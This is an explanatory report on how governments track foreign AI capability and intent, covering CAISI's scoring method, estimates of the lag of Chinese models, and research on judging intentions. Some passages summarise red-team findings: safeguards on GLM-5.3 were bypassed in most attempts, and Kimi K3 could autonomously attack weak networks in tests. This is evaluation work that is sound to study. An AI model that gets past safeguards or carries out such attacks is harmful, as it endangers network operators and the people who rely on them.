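# Capability and intent in how governments monitor other countries' AI progress

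## What governments watch when they track another country's AI

Governments monitor foreign artificial intelligence (AI) by continually collecting and analyzing information about another country's progress, from both secret and open sources. Their main purpose is to learn of a threat while they can still respond. The time between detecting a threat and the moment it can do harm is called the warning time. AI is harder to track than the fleets and missiles that states have long watched, because private companies build most of it, largely for civilian customers, and a model can improve sharply without any change that a satellite could photograph.

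### Why states follow foreign AI

In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), a group of 18 agencies, wrote that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts. The agencies also saw potential for AI to help design weapons and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. A rival that gets such uses working first may have an advantage that others see only once fighting starts.

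Cyber operations are a nearer concern. When Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI), she said that AI would likely accelerate cyber threats, with both attackers and defenders gaining speed (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Her example was an August 2025 extortion operation in which the perpetrators used an AI tool against government bodies, health services and religious institutions. She did not name a country, but Defense One's report on the hearing, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), called the operation China-run. The case is evidence of what an AI tool lets an attacker do, whether or not that attribution is right, but it tells us about China only if it is.

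The agencies also treat economic strength as a security matter. They wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that other powers' progress challenges U.S. competitiveness and security. They gave particular attention to advanced chips because only a few regions make them and several governments want to produce their own.

Governments also worry about being surprised by a rival's advance. The Record quoted John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, as saying it would not be "misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The comparison is loose, since people use these models mostly for ordinary work, but it shows how seriously an intelligence chief would take being late to notice such an advance. Some of this worry is about systems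 that do not yet exist, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, so two governments may be watching for different things.

### What there is to watch

An AI model learns from data during training, when computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs become useful. The processing power for this work, which comes mainly from specialised chips, is called compute. Developers need it both to train a model and to run it afterwards. Compute depends on physical things that an outside observer can count, such as chips, data centres and power supplies.

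Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A foreign government can download such a model and test it directly, without spying. A country may also use an open-weight model it could not have built. Closed models are harder to judge. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that China operates models it has not released, so the real gap between China and the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

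An analyst who estimated a country's AI ability from its chips alone would also miss whatever its developers had gained through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model gains part of the strong model's ability, often at much lower cost.

Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or an intruder exploit them. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports a similar difficulty with weapons of mass destruction, where dual-use technologies make it harder to tell whether a programme has begun or how far it has progressed.

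Analysts can measure a country's progress against a rival or against a fixed level of ability. The first measure is lag, the time by which one country's best model trails another's, usually given in months. The second uses a threshold, a level of ability that matters for security in itself, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. A country can reach a threshold even if its best model is a year behind a rival's.

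### Capability and intent

A state's AI capability is what it could do with AI, given its models, chips, people and institutions. It exists whether or not anyone in the government plans to use it.

Intent is what a state's leaders aim or plan to do with AI. It includes aims they may form later, so even a complete record of their current aims would not fully reveal it.

Suppose a country is on good terms with a neighbour that has a large army. The neighbour has the capability to invade but no intent to. If a border dispute breaks out next spring, the neighbour's intent will have changed, but its army will be the same size.

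Intelligence work has long paired capability with intent, and American law does too. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organisations or persons. Activities are what a state is visibly doing, and analysts use them as evidence of its capabilities and intentions. For example, a new data centre adds to a state's capability, and the ministry that pays for it may be a clue to the state's intent. Analysts call such a sign an indicator when they have chosen it in advance as something that would show a change in capability or intention.

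A government that monitors foreign AI has three decisions to make, and it can get one right and another wrong.

No agency can follow everything, so governments set monitoring priorities, which rank subjects for scarce collection and analysis. An agency that tracked only a country's best model, the obvious subject, would miss how its armed forces absorb AI and where else its developers compete. The Cipher Brief disputes the best model's importance for war, arguing that a lead of months means little when armed forces take years to absorb AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that constraints on industry and Beijing's policy focus have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other axes of progress. Priorities also shift with politics and events. Defense One compared three years of American threat assessments and found that AI-made disinformation and election interference,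 prominent in 2024, had almost vanished from them by 2026, although allied governments still warned about both.

An agency also has to decide whether to put capability or intent first. If it starts with capability, it will study any state able to do serious harm with AI, including allies. If it starts with intent, it will concentrate on governments that appear hostile and may know little about a capable ally. Both approaches cover a hostile state with strong AI, but only the second covers a hostile state whose AI is still weak.

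Finally, a government must decide whether its monitoring will name particular states. Country-specific monitoring has rules or priorities that do, such as an order to assess every Chinese model. Country-neutral monitoring applies to what is done or developed, whichever state does it. An example would be an order to assess every foreign model that passes a set score on a test of hacking skill. This choice is separate from the one about capability and intent, because a government could name China for its chips and engineers without any view about the aims of China's leaders.

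### Who does the watching

Intelligence agencies do the secret part of the work, while government test institutes run models and measure what they can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models, and Britain has its own testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These tests give direct evidence of a model's ability but none of what a foreign government plans to do with it.

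Legislatures monitor other countries' AI partly through intelligence agencies. In the United States, the Senate and House intelligence committees review the agencies' work and help decide their funding, and Congress requires the annual threat assessment by law. Members can also ask for new monitoring. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June puts capability first. It proposes an analytical cell that would write classified assessments of adversaries' military AI at least once a year, covering autonomous weapons, command and control, cyber operations and other uses. The cell would also keep a classified database on AI in the People's Republic of China.

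Researchers outside government work from public material such as technical papers, company filings, procurement notices and speeches. Intelligence officers call this material "open-source", which here means publicly available and is unrelated to open-weight models. Think tanks and journalists cannot intercept messages, but others can check their evidence, which is rarely possible with a secret report.

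The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* describes six steps in producing an assessment. In planning, the president, the National Security Council and the major departments say what they need to know. In June 2026, for example, the president used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order the agencies to prioritise foreign AI. To find out whether a country can train a frontier model on chips it makes itself, agencies might collect satellite images of data centres, intercepted messages, reports from human sources inside a chip company, and published engineering papers. Processing makes the raw material usable by translating, decoding and sorting it. Analysts then weigh the pieces against one another, write a judgement, and note the gaps, which become new requirements for collection. In dissemination, the finished assessment goes to the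 people who asked for it. Evaluation is listed last but goes on throughout, and readers' follow-up questions start the process again.

Intelligence on other countries' AI has usually gone to officials and military commanders. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026), which relies on Washington Post reporting, the CIA has begun to share top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI with leading American developers, which departs from a decades-old policy. The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is.

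### The March 2026 assessment on AI and China

The Annual Threat Assessment is the US intelligence agencies' official public account of threats to the United States, mainly over the coming year. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, prepares it with all the agencies. The public text gives only part of what the agencies think, and policymakers can ask for more in a classified setting. According to Defense One, the 2026 edition treats AI far more prominently than the previous two did, and more as something that shapes all the other threats than as a separate threat.

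The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote only a few sentences about China and AI. Sorting them by the kind of claim they make is useful because each kind needs different evidence.

| Statement in the assessment | Kind of claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| China is the most capable competitor in AI | Capability | It ranks what states can do |
| China has a sizeable talent pool, extensive datasets and government funding | Capability | These are the means of building and using AI |
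| China aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030 | Aim | It concerns what leaders want |
| China will likely speed up efforts to depend less on the United States for chips and AI | Aim, with a forecast of activity | Success would add to capability later |
| China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad | Activity | It is evidence for capability and, more weakly, for aims |

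The ranking and the 2030 aim are separate findings, although they appear in the same sentence. China could be the strongest competitor without wanting first place, or want first place and have no prospect of reaching it. Tests and chip counts provide evidence about the ranking, whereas evidence about the aim has to come from plans, speeches, budgets or secret sources.

The 2030 aim is also only an ambition to have more capability, and the agencies do not state in the AI section what China would do with the lead. A country might seek first place in AI for exports, prestige, military power or all three. The agencies were more precise about Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, and assessed capability and intent separately. They wrote that China's military is developing plans and capabilities to take the island by force if directed to, and that China's leaders do not currently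 plan to invade in 2027 and would prefer to achieve unification without force.

The previous year's edition said more about intended use. Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reports that in March 2025 the agencies wrote that China's military likely planned to use large language models, the kind of AI that produces text, to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks. They also wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States by 2030. The 2026 sentence states the aim without any word of probability. The agencies may have become more certain, or they may only have written more briefly, and the public text doesn't show which.

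Outside critics mostly did not object to the AI passage. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, approved of its treatment of AI as a force multiplier for adversaries' operations. They criticized the agencies for hedging on current cyber operations and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis.

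## What a state's AI capability is and how it is measured

A state's AI capability has four layers. The lowest is inputs: compute, people, data and energy. Developers turn these into models, companies and ministries put the models to use, and armed forces build them into weapons, planning and intelligence work. Strength in one layer makes the next easier to build but does not guarantee it, so a country can train an excellent model that its army never adopts.

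### Four layers of capability

Outsiders can see part of each layer.

| Layer | What outsiders can observe | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data centres, power supply, recorded chip sales, research papers | Smuggled chips, training data, how much of the hardware is running |
| Best models | Test scores, published parameters, prices | Models that developers have not released |
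| Use across the economy and government | Downloads, surveys, procurement notices | How much the work has changed as a result |
| Military integration | Tenders, exercises, doctrine, equipment on display | Classified systems, and how well units use them |

China in 2026 shows how a country can lead at one layer and trail at another. Its developers give away most of their models, which are now used around the world. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. No other model family there had as many. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz writes that Chinese models have more downloads on the site than American ones, although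 the best American models still perform better. He thinks adoption matters more than performance, because a cheap model that is good enough can spread through an economy faster than the best one.

Downloads measure this layer only loosely. They come from all over the world, so they are weak evidence of how much Chinese factories or ministries use AI, and many people download a model without ever relying on it. Downloads also don't closely track capability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found that a month later it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had over the same period.

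Evidence on the military layer is much thinner. In a report that appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. If that is right, China's military use of AI models lags behind its development of them.

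### Chinese compute

A developer can have enough compute to train a model but too little to offer it widely, and DeepSeek appears to be in that position. Chris McGuire, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the company admits it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro, its strongest model of spring 2026, to most customers.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train the model. According to McGuire, US officials assert that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips, which are made by the American company Nvidia and which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. DeepSeek named its training chips in the paper on its previous main model but not in the one on V4. It adapted V4 to run on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, so some of its future compute may come from chips made in China.

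None of these statements gives a number of chips, and any national total would have a wide margin of error. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst has good records of 500,000 legally imported chips. She thinks smugglers brought in another 50,000 to 300,000, and that domestic factories made 200,000 to 800,000, each doing half the work of an imported chip. Her total then ranges from the equivalent of 650,000 imported chips to 1.2 million, even though she knows the number of legal imports exactly. She would still have to work out how many of the chips are installed and running, and how many additional chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

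Analysts also disagree about how much a shortage of chips holds back Chinese models. McGuire thinks American export controls have helped produce a lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts see Chinese companies taking a leaner approach, which gives up some performance to save compute. The analysts leave open which approach will do better. The more efficiency can make up for missing chips, the more a chip count will understate what a country's developers can build.

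### How CAISI turns test answers into a score

Testing the finished models avoids much of this guesswork. CAISI has published the fullest account of how a government does this, mainly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company.

Testing a model starts with choosing benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Most were public. One of the exceptions was PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks secret because developers may train a model, deliberately or by accident, on test questions published online, and the model's score then overstates its ability.

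CAISI downloads each Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own cloud servers, using the developer's recommended settings. To check the set-up, it reproduces some of the developer's published scores. It reaches American closed models through online services, with some safeguards switched off so that refusals don't lower the results. On the longer tasks, models get a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

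This produces a large grid of successes and failures. A plain average of the grid would be misleading, because a model that had faced harder tasks would look worse than it was. CAISI therefore uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. In the simple version that CAISI chose, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θᵢ, and the task's difficulty, δⱼ:

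pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave each of the five subject areas equal weight, so an area with many tasks did not count for more.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of *D* points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400), so a 200-point lead roughly triples them.

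V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro was therefore 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^1.15, or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success. The same arithmetic gives the chances for easier and harder tasks:

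| Task | V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 9 percentage points on the easy task and 51 on the hard one, although the difference in ability is the same. Easy tests will therefore make two countries look closer than hard tests will.

Using a single score also assumes that models differ only in overall ability, not in what they are good at. V4 Pro's results fit that assumption badly, because it solved 97% of the problems on one mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but scored only 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. For a government worried about one danger, such as hacking, the score in that area is more useful than the overall one, which is why CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking.

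### How a score becomes a lag

To convert differences in score into a lag in time, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It then fits one straight line through the American models that beat every earlier American model, and another through the Chinese models that beat every earlier Chinese model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. A quicker way to estimate it is to find an older American model that scored about the same as the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, and CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

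These figures also give a rough idea of how fast the best American models were improving. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher, so the best American models had gained nearly 60 points a month since GPT-5. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress.

The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own paper, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

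### Results since September 2025

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first results on Chinese models in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at a 35% lower average cost.

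Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's best model. Kimi scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but solved 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%. CAISI still saw growing depth in Chinese AI, because more companies were building models nearly as capable as the country's best.

Besides the eight-month lag, the V4 Pro evaluation in May 2026 found that DeepSeek had become cheaper. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Price affects national capability because a state with a fixed budget can run a cheaper model more often.

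Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have prepared for.

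In July the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models reached between step 28 and step 29. The testers called their work preliminary because they could run only some of their usual tests, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

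Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, according to NIST, and CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on September 17. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had the model attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any openly available model, but trailed the leaders. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30. It found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

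CAISI has since changed its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate, which includes assessing the capabilities of adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The mandate therefore covers the use of AI across the economy as well as the best models.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

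Others have also estimated the lag. DeepSeek gave its own figure in its paper on V4. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports an estimate that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave in June 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry did the same for the research group Epoch AI after GLM-5.3 came out. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave his personal judgment of that model's overall ability.

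| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and US models, five subject areas | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and closed models, overall | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 |
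| Sacks, quoted by Axios | China and the United States | 6 to 9 |
| CNAS, translated by 虎嗅网 | China and the United States | 3 to 12 |

The estimates are closer together than they look, because they measure different things. Some cover only hacking, while others cover all capabilities. Some compare two countries, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons are nearly equivalent only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. An estimate for V4 also may not apply to a model from another company four months later. Given these differences, a lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence from 2026.

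It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so in hacking the lag had shrunk by the summer of 2026. In November, however, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. The gap in ability can also widen even if the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but adds that "the months are denser now", since the leading models improve more in each one.

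Other sources suggest that hardly any gap remains. According to Axios, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but the American figures also show the gap narrowing. These percentages are gaps in test scores. On tests that most leading models nearly pass, a few percentage points may still correspond to many months of progress, so a small gap in scores can be consistent with a lag of half a year.

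Some programmers distrust CAISI's figures. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular discussion thread in which commenters called the V4 Pro evaluation a "hit piece". They complained that secret tests such as PortBench put open-weight models at a disadvantage because the models' developers cannot prepare for the tests. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results.

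That answers the suspicion that CAISI picked whichever tests made DeepSeek look bad, but it doesn't prove that the set as a whole is fair. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, gave people grounds for suspicion when he declared that the first evaluation showed "American AI dominates". The complaint about secrecy is weaker, since a secret test is equally unfamiliar to every developer unless some of them have had special access to it. CAISI's hacking figures also have good outside support, because UK AISI used its own set of short hacking tasks and likewise found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The overall lag has had less independent checking, so the hacking figures deserve more trust.

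### Lag and threshold

A model can lag behind the leaders and still cross a capability threshold, as Kimi K3 did. It completed over 11 fewer steps on average than the American models in the simulated network attack, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models finished it in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

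One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. If the true rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 22 times has a 90% chance. A weaker model can therefore be dangerous even if it is unreliable, as long as it is cheap to run repeatedly. UK AISI estimated that a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

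On a real network, though, repeated attempts would be riskier for the attacker. The simulation had no defenders or security software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through the network. Kimi K3 has crossed a threshold for poorly protected networks, but the test does not show how it would do against well-protected ones.

Lag also helps predict when a rival will reach a threshold the leader has already passed. UK AISI treats it as preparation time for defenders. In April 2026 two American closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. If open-weight models followed by the usual 4 to 7 months, they would reach the same level between August and November. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight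 models would repeat those jumps.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, at the early end of that range. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete software attacks without human help. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the dangers of a rival's free model, but Irregular's results also show a marked advance in open models.

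Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag for the same model need not contradict this, even though Mythos Preview was only four months old when GLM-5.3 came out. Fasano and colleagues asked whether GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, while Barry compared overall hacking scores.

A government that wants to know whether export controls are preserving a lead should ask its analysts for the lag. If it is deciding when hospitals and power companies must have stronger defences, it should ask when others will reach the threshold, meaning when they will first have a dangerous model. It would need that date even if its own country were years ahead.

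### What the tests leave out

Testers can examine only the models they can access. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's head of security, told Axios, speaking of China, that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". He offered no evidence of a hidden model, and China's chip shortage makes a large secret lead less likely. The shortage doesn't rule one out, because running a model for a few users takes far fewer chips than running one for the public.

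Test scores include ability gained through distillation, but they can't be used to tell how much of it there is. This matters more for forecasts than for judging the present danger, because an ability is just as dangerous if it came from distillation. A developer that depends on copying American models may progress more slowly when American companies block access, and it will struggle to overtake them by copying. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the model's weak hacking results to allegations of distillation. That explanation is a guess, but a plausible one, because distillation passes on only what the stronger model's answers contain, and American developers block many answers about hacking.

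The tests may also understate what a determined state could get from a model. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A military or intelligence service could train the model further on its own data, remove the safeguards and spend far more on each task than a testing institute does. It could also run thousands of copies at once if it had the chips, whereas a benchmark measures one attempt at a time.

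Military use is the largest omission from these measures. An analyst can infer from a high score on hacking or mathematics that a model could help an armed force, but not whether any unit has it on a secure network, has staff who trust it, or has changed its plans because of it. CNAS found that Chinese models had not yet been widely deployed. That finding would be out of date soon after a decision to deploy them, and no benchmark would show the change. Analysts have to look for evidence of deployment in tenders, exercises and secret reporting.

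## What a state's intent is and what counts as evidence of it

What a government will do with a capable model depends on its intent, which includes what its leaders want, what they plan and what they order. Each needs different evidence, because leaders can want something for decades without planning how to get it, and armed forces draw up many plans that they are never ordered to carry out.

### Kinds of intent

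A long-term aim is an outcome that leaders want, such as first place in AI by 2030. A plan sets out the steps and means of reaching it. Leaders decide when they commit to a plan, for instance by giving an order or releasing money. They may also be willing to act if an opportunity arises, although they have not yet decided anything.

| Kind of intent | Example in AI | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
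| Long-term aim | Leaders want their country to lead the world in AI | Speeches and party documents that repeat the aim for years |
| Plan | A ministry has a schedule for putting AI into air defence | Planning papers, tenders, training courses |
| Decision | Leaders have told one company to build AGI and reserved chips for it | Orders, budget transfers, chips taken from other users |
| Willingness to act | Leaders would use AI to attack a rival's power grid if war broke out | Exercises, doctrine, conduct in earlier crises |

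China's leaders appear to have some of these intentions towards Taiwan and not others. Unification is their long-term aim, and the March 2026 assessment found military planning for an invasion but no current plan to launch one in 2027. China's military has also written that it will use force if peaceful unification becomes impossible (Bick and Potter, 2026, *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*). This is a declared willingness to act under a condition, and an analyst who reported only that China "intends" to take Taiwan would leave out that condition.

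Willingness is easy to miss, because a state waiting for an opportunity can behave for years like one that is content with its position. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, calls such a state opportunistic. It wants a better position and may have plans for getting one, but doesn't pursue them while doing so seems to require large sacrifices. The book distinguishes opportunistic states from expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power beyond their borders, and status quo states, which want only to keep their relative position. In AI, an opportunistic government might spend little on a race for AGI and still exploit a breakthrough by one of its companies within weeks.

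Two governments with the same aim can also differ in how badly they want it. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) separates the content of a state's goals (how far its preferred outcome is from the observer's) from their intensity (how much the state values getting its way). For example, if two governments both want to reach AGI first, one might be content to subsidise a few laboratories while the other might be ready to risk a war over chip factories.

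Any of these intentions can change. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato says a state may revise its plans because of new leaders, second thoughts by the same leaders, shifts in power, new alliances or technological innovations. AI could be one of those innovations. Bick and Potter suggest that Beijing might change its timetable for Taiwan, the centre of advanced chipmaking, if officials concluded they were falling behind in the AGI race. An accurate report on China's intentions towards the island could therefore go out of date because an American company released a better model.

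### A government's aims and its companies' aims

Outsiders often attribute companies' intentions to the state. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, but that this is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. If he is right, a DeepSeek founder's remarks about AGI are good evidence of the company's intent but not of the Chinese government's.

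A company's conduct is stronger evidence of the state's intent when officials ordered it, paid for it or had to approve it. Even then, the officials may have gone along with something the company wanted to do anyway. Bick and Potter recommend that intelligence agencies map the links between officials, companies, investors and universities, partly because private companies now make many of the breakthroughs that state laboratories once made. A government can also adopt a company's project late, as Beijing might with DeepSeek's work on AGI.

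### How leaders and agencies judge intentions

Yarhi-Milo studied what observers use as evidence of an adversary's intentions. Her 2013 article compares three accounts, and her 2014 book adds a fourth, on military doctrine, according to Global Policy's *Book Review*.

- **Capabilities.** Observers look at the size and growth of the adversary's forces, especially in comparison with their own. A build-up is expensive, so they take it as a sign of hostile aims.
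- **Military doctrine.** They look at how the adversary's forces expect to fight, for example whether they train mainly for attack or for defence.
- **Costly behaviour.** They look at actions other than arming that a state with different aims would avoid. Yarhi-Milo examines joining or leaving binding institutions, intervening in weaker countries or withdrawing from them, and signing arms control agreements.
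- **Selective attention.** Observers notice different things. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, above all their impressions of people they have met. Intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's weapons.

The last account is Yarhi-Milo's own. She tested it on British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939 and on American views of the Soviet Union under President Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. For each account, she checked whether opinions about the adversary changed at the time and in the direction it predicted. She then looked at the reasons people gave for their opinions, because a match could be a coincidence.

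Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet actions. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had come to office with the most negative view of Moscow among them. During 1978 he decided that Soviet involvement in Africa was part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were only trying to exploit opportunities. In February of that year, Brzezinski sent Carter a table that classified Soviet behaviour as benign, neutral or malignant. The table did not include Soviet military capabilities.

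Carter changed his mind about Soviet intentions when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The cost of the invasion can't fully explain this, since Vance saw the same invasion and called it an aberration. Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter also felt betrayed, because he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when they met in Vienna that June.

American intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet weapons. They disagreed about those intentions, but the agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly also expected a more aggressive foreign policy. By mid-1988, President Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz had concluded, largely from their meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, that Soviet aims had become far less hostile. The agencies, still relying on weapons as evidence, treated Gorbachev's arms control offers as a ploy and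 did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989.

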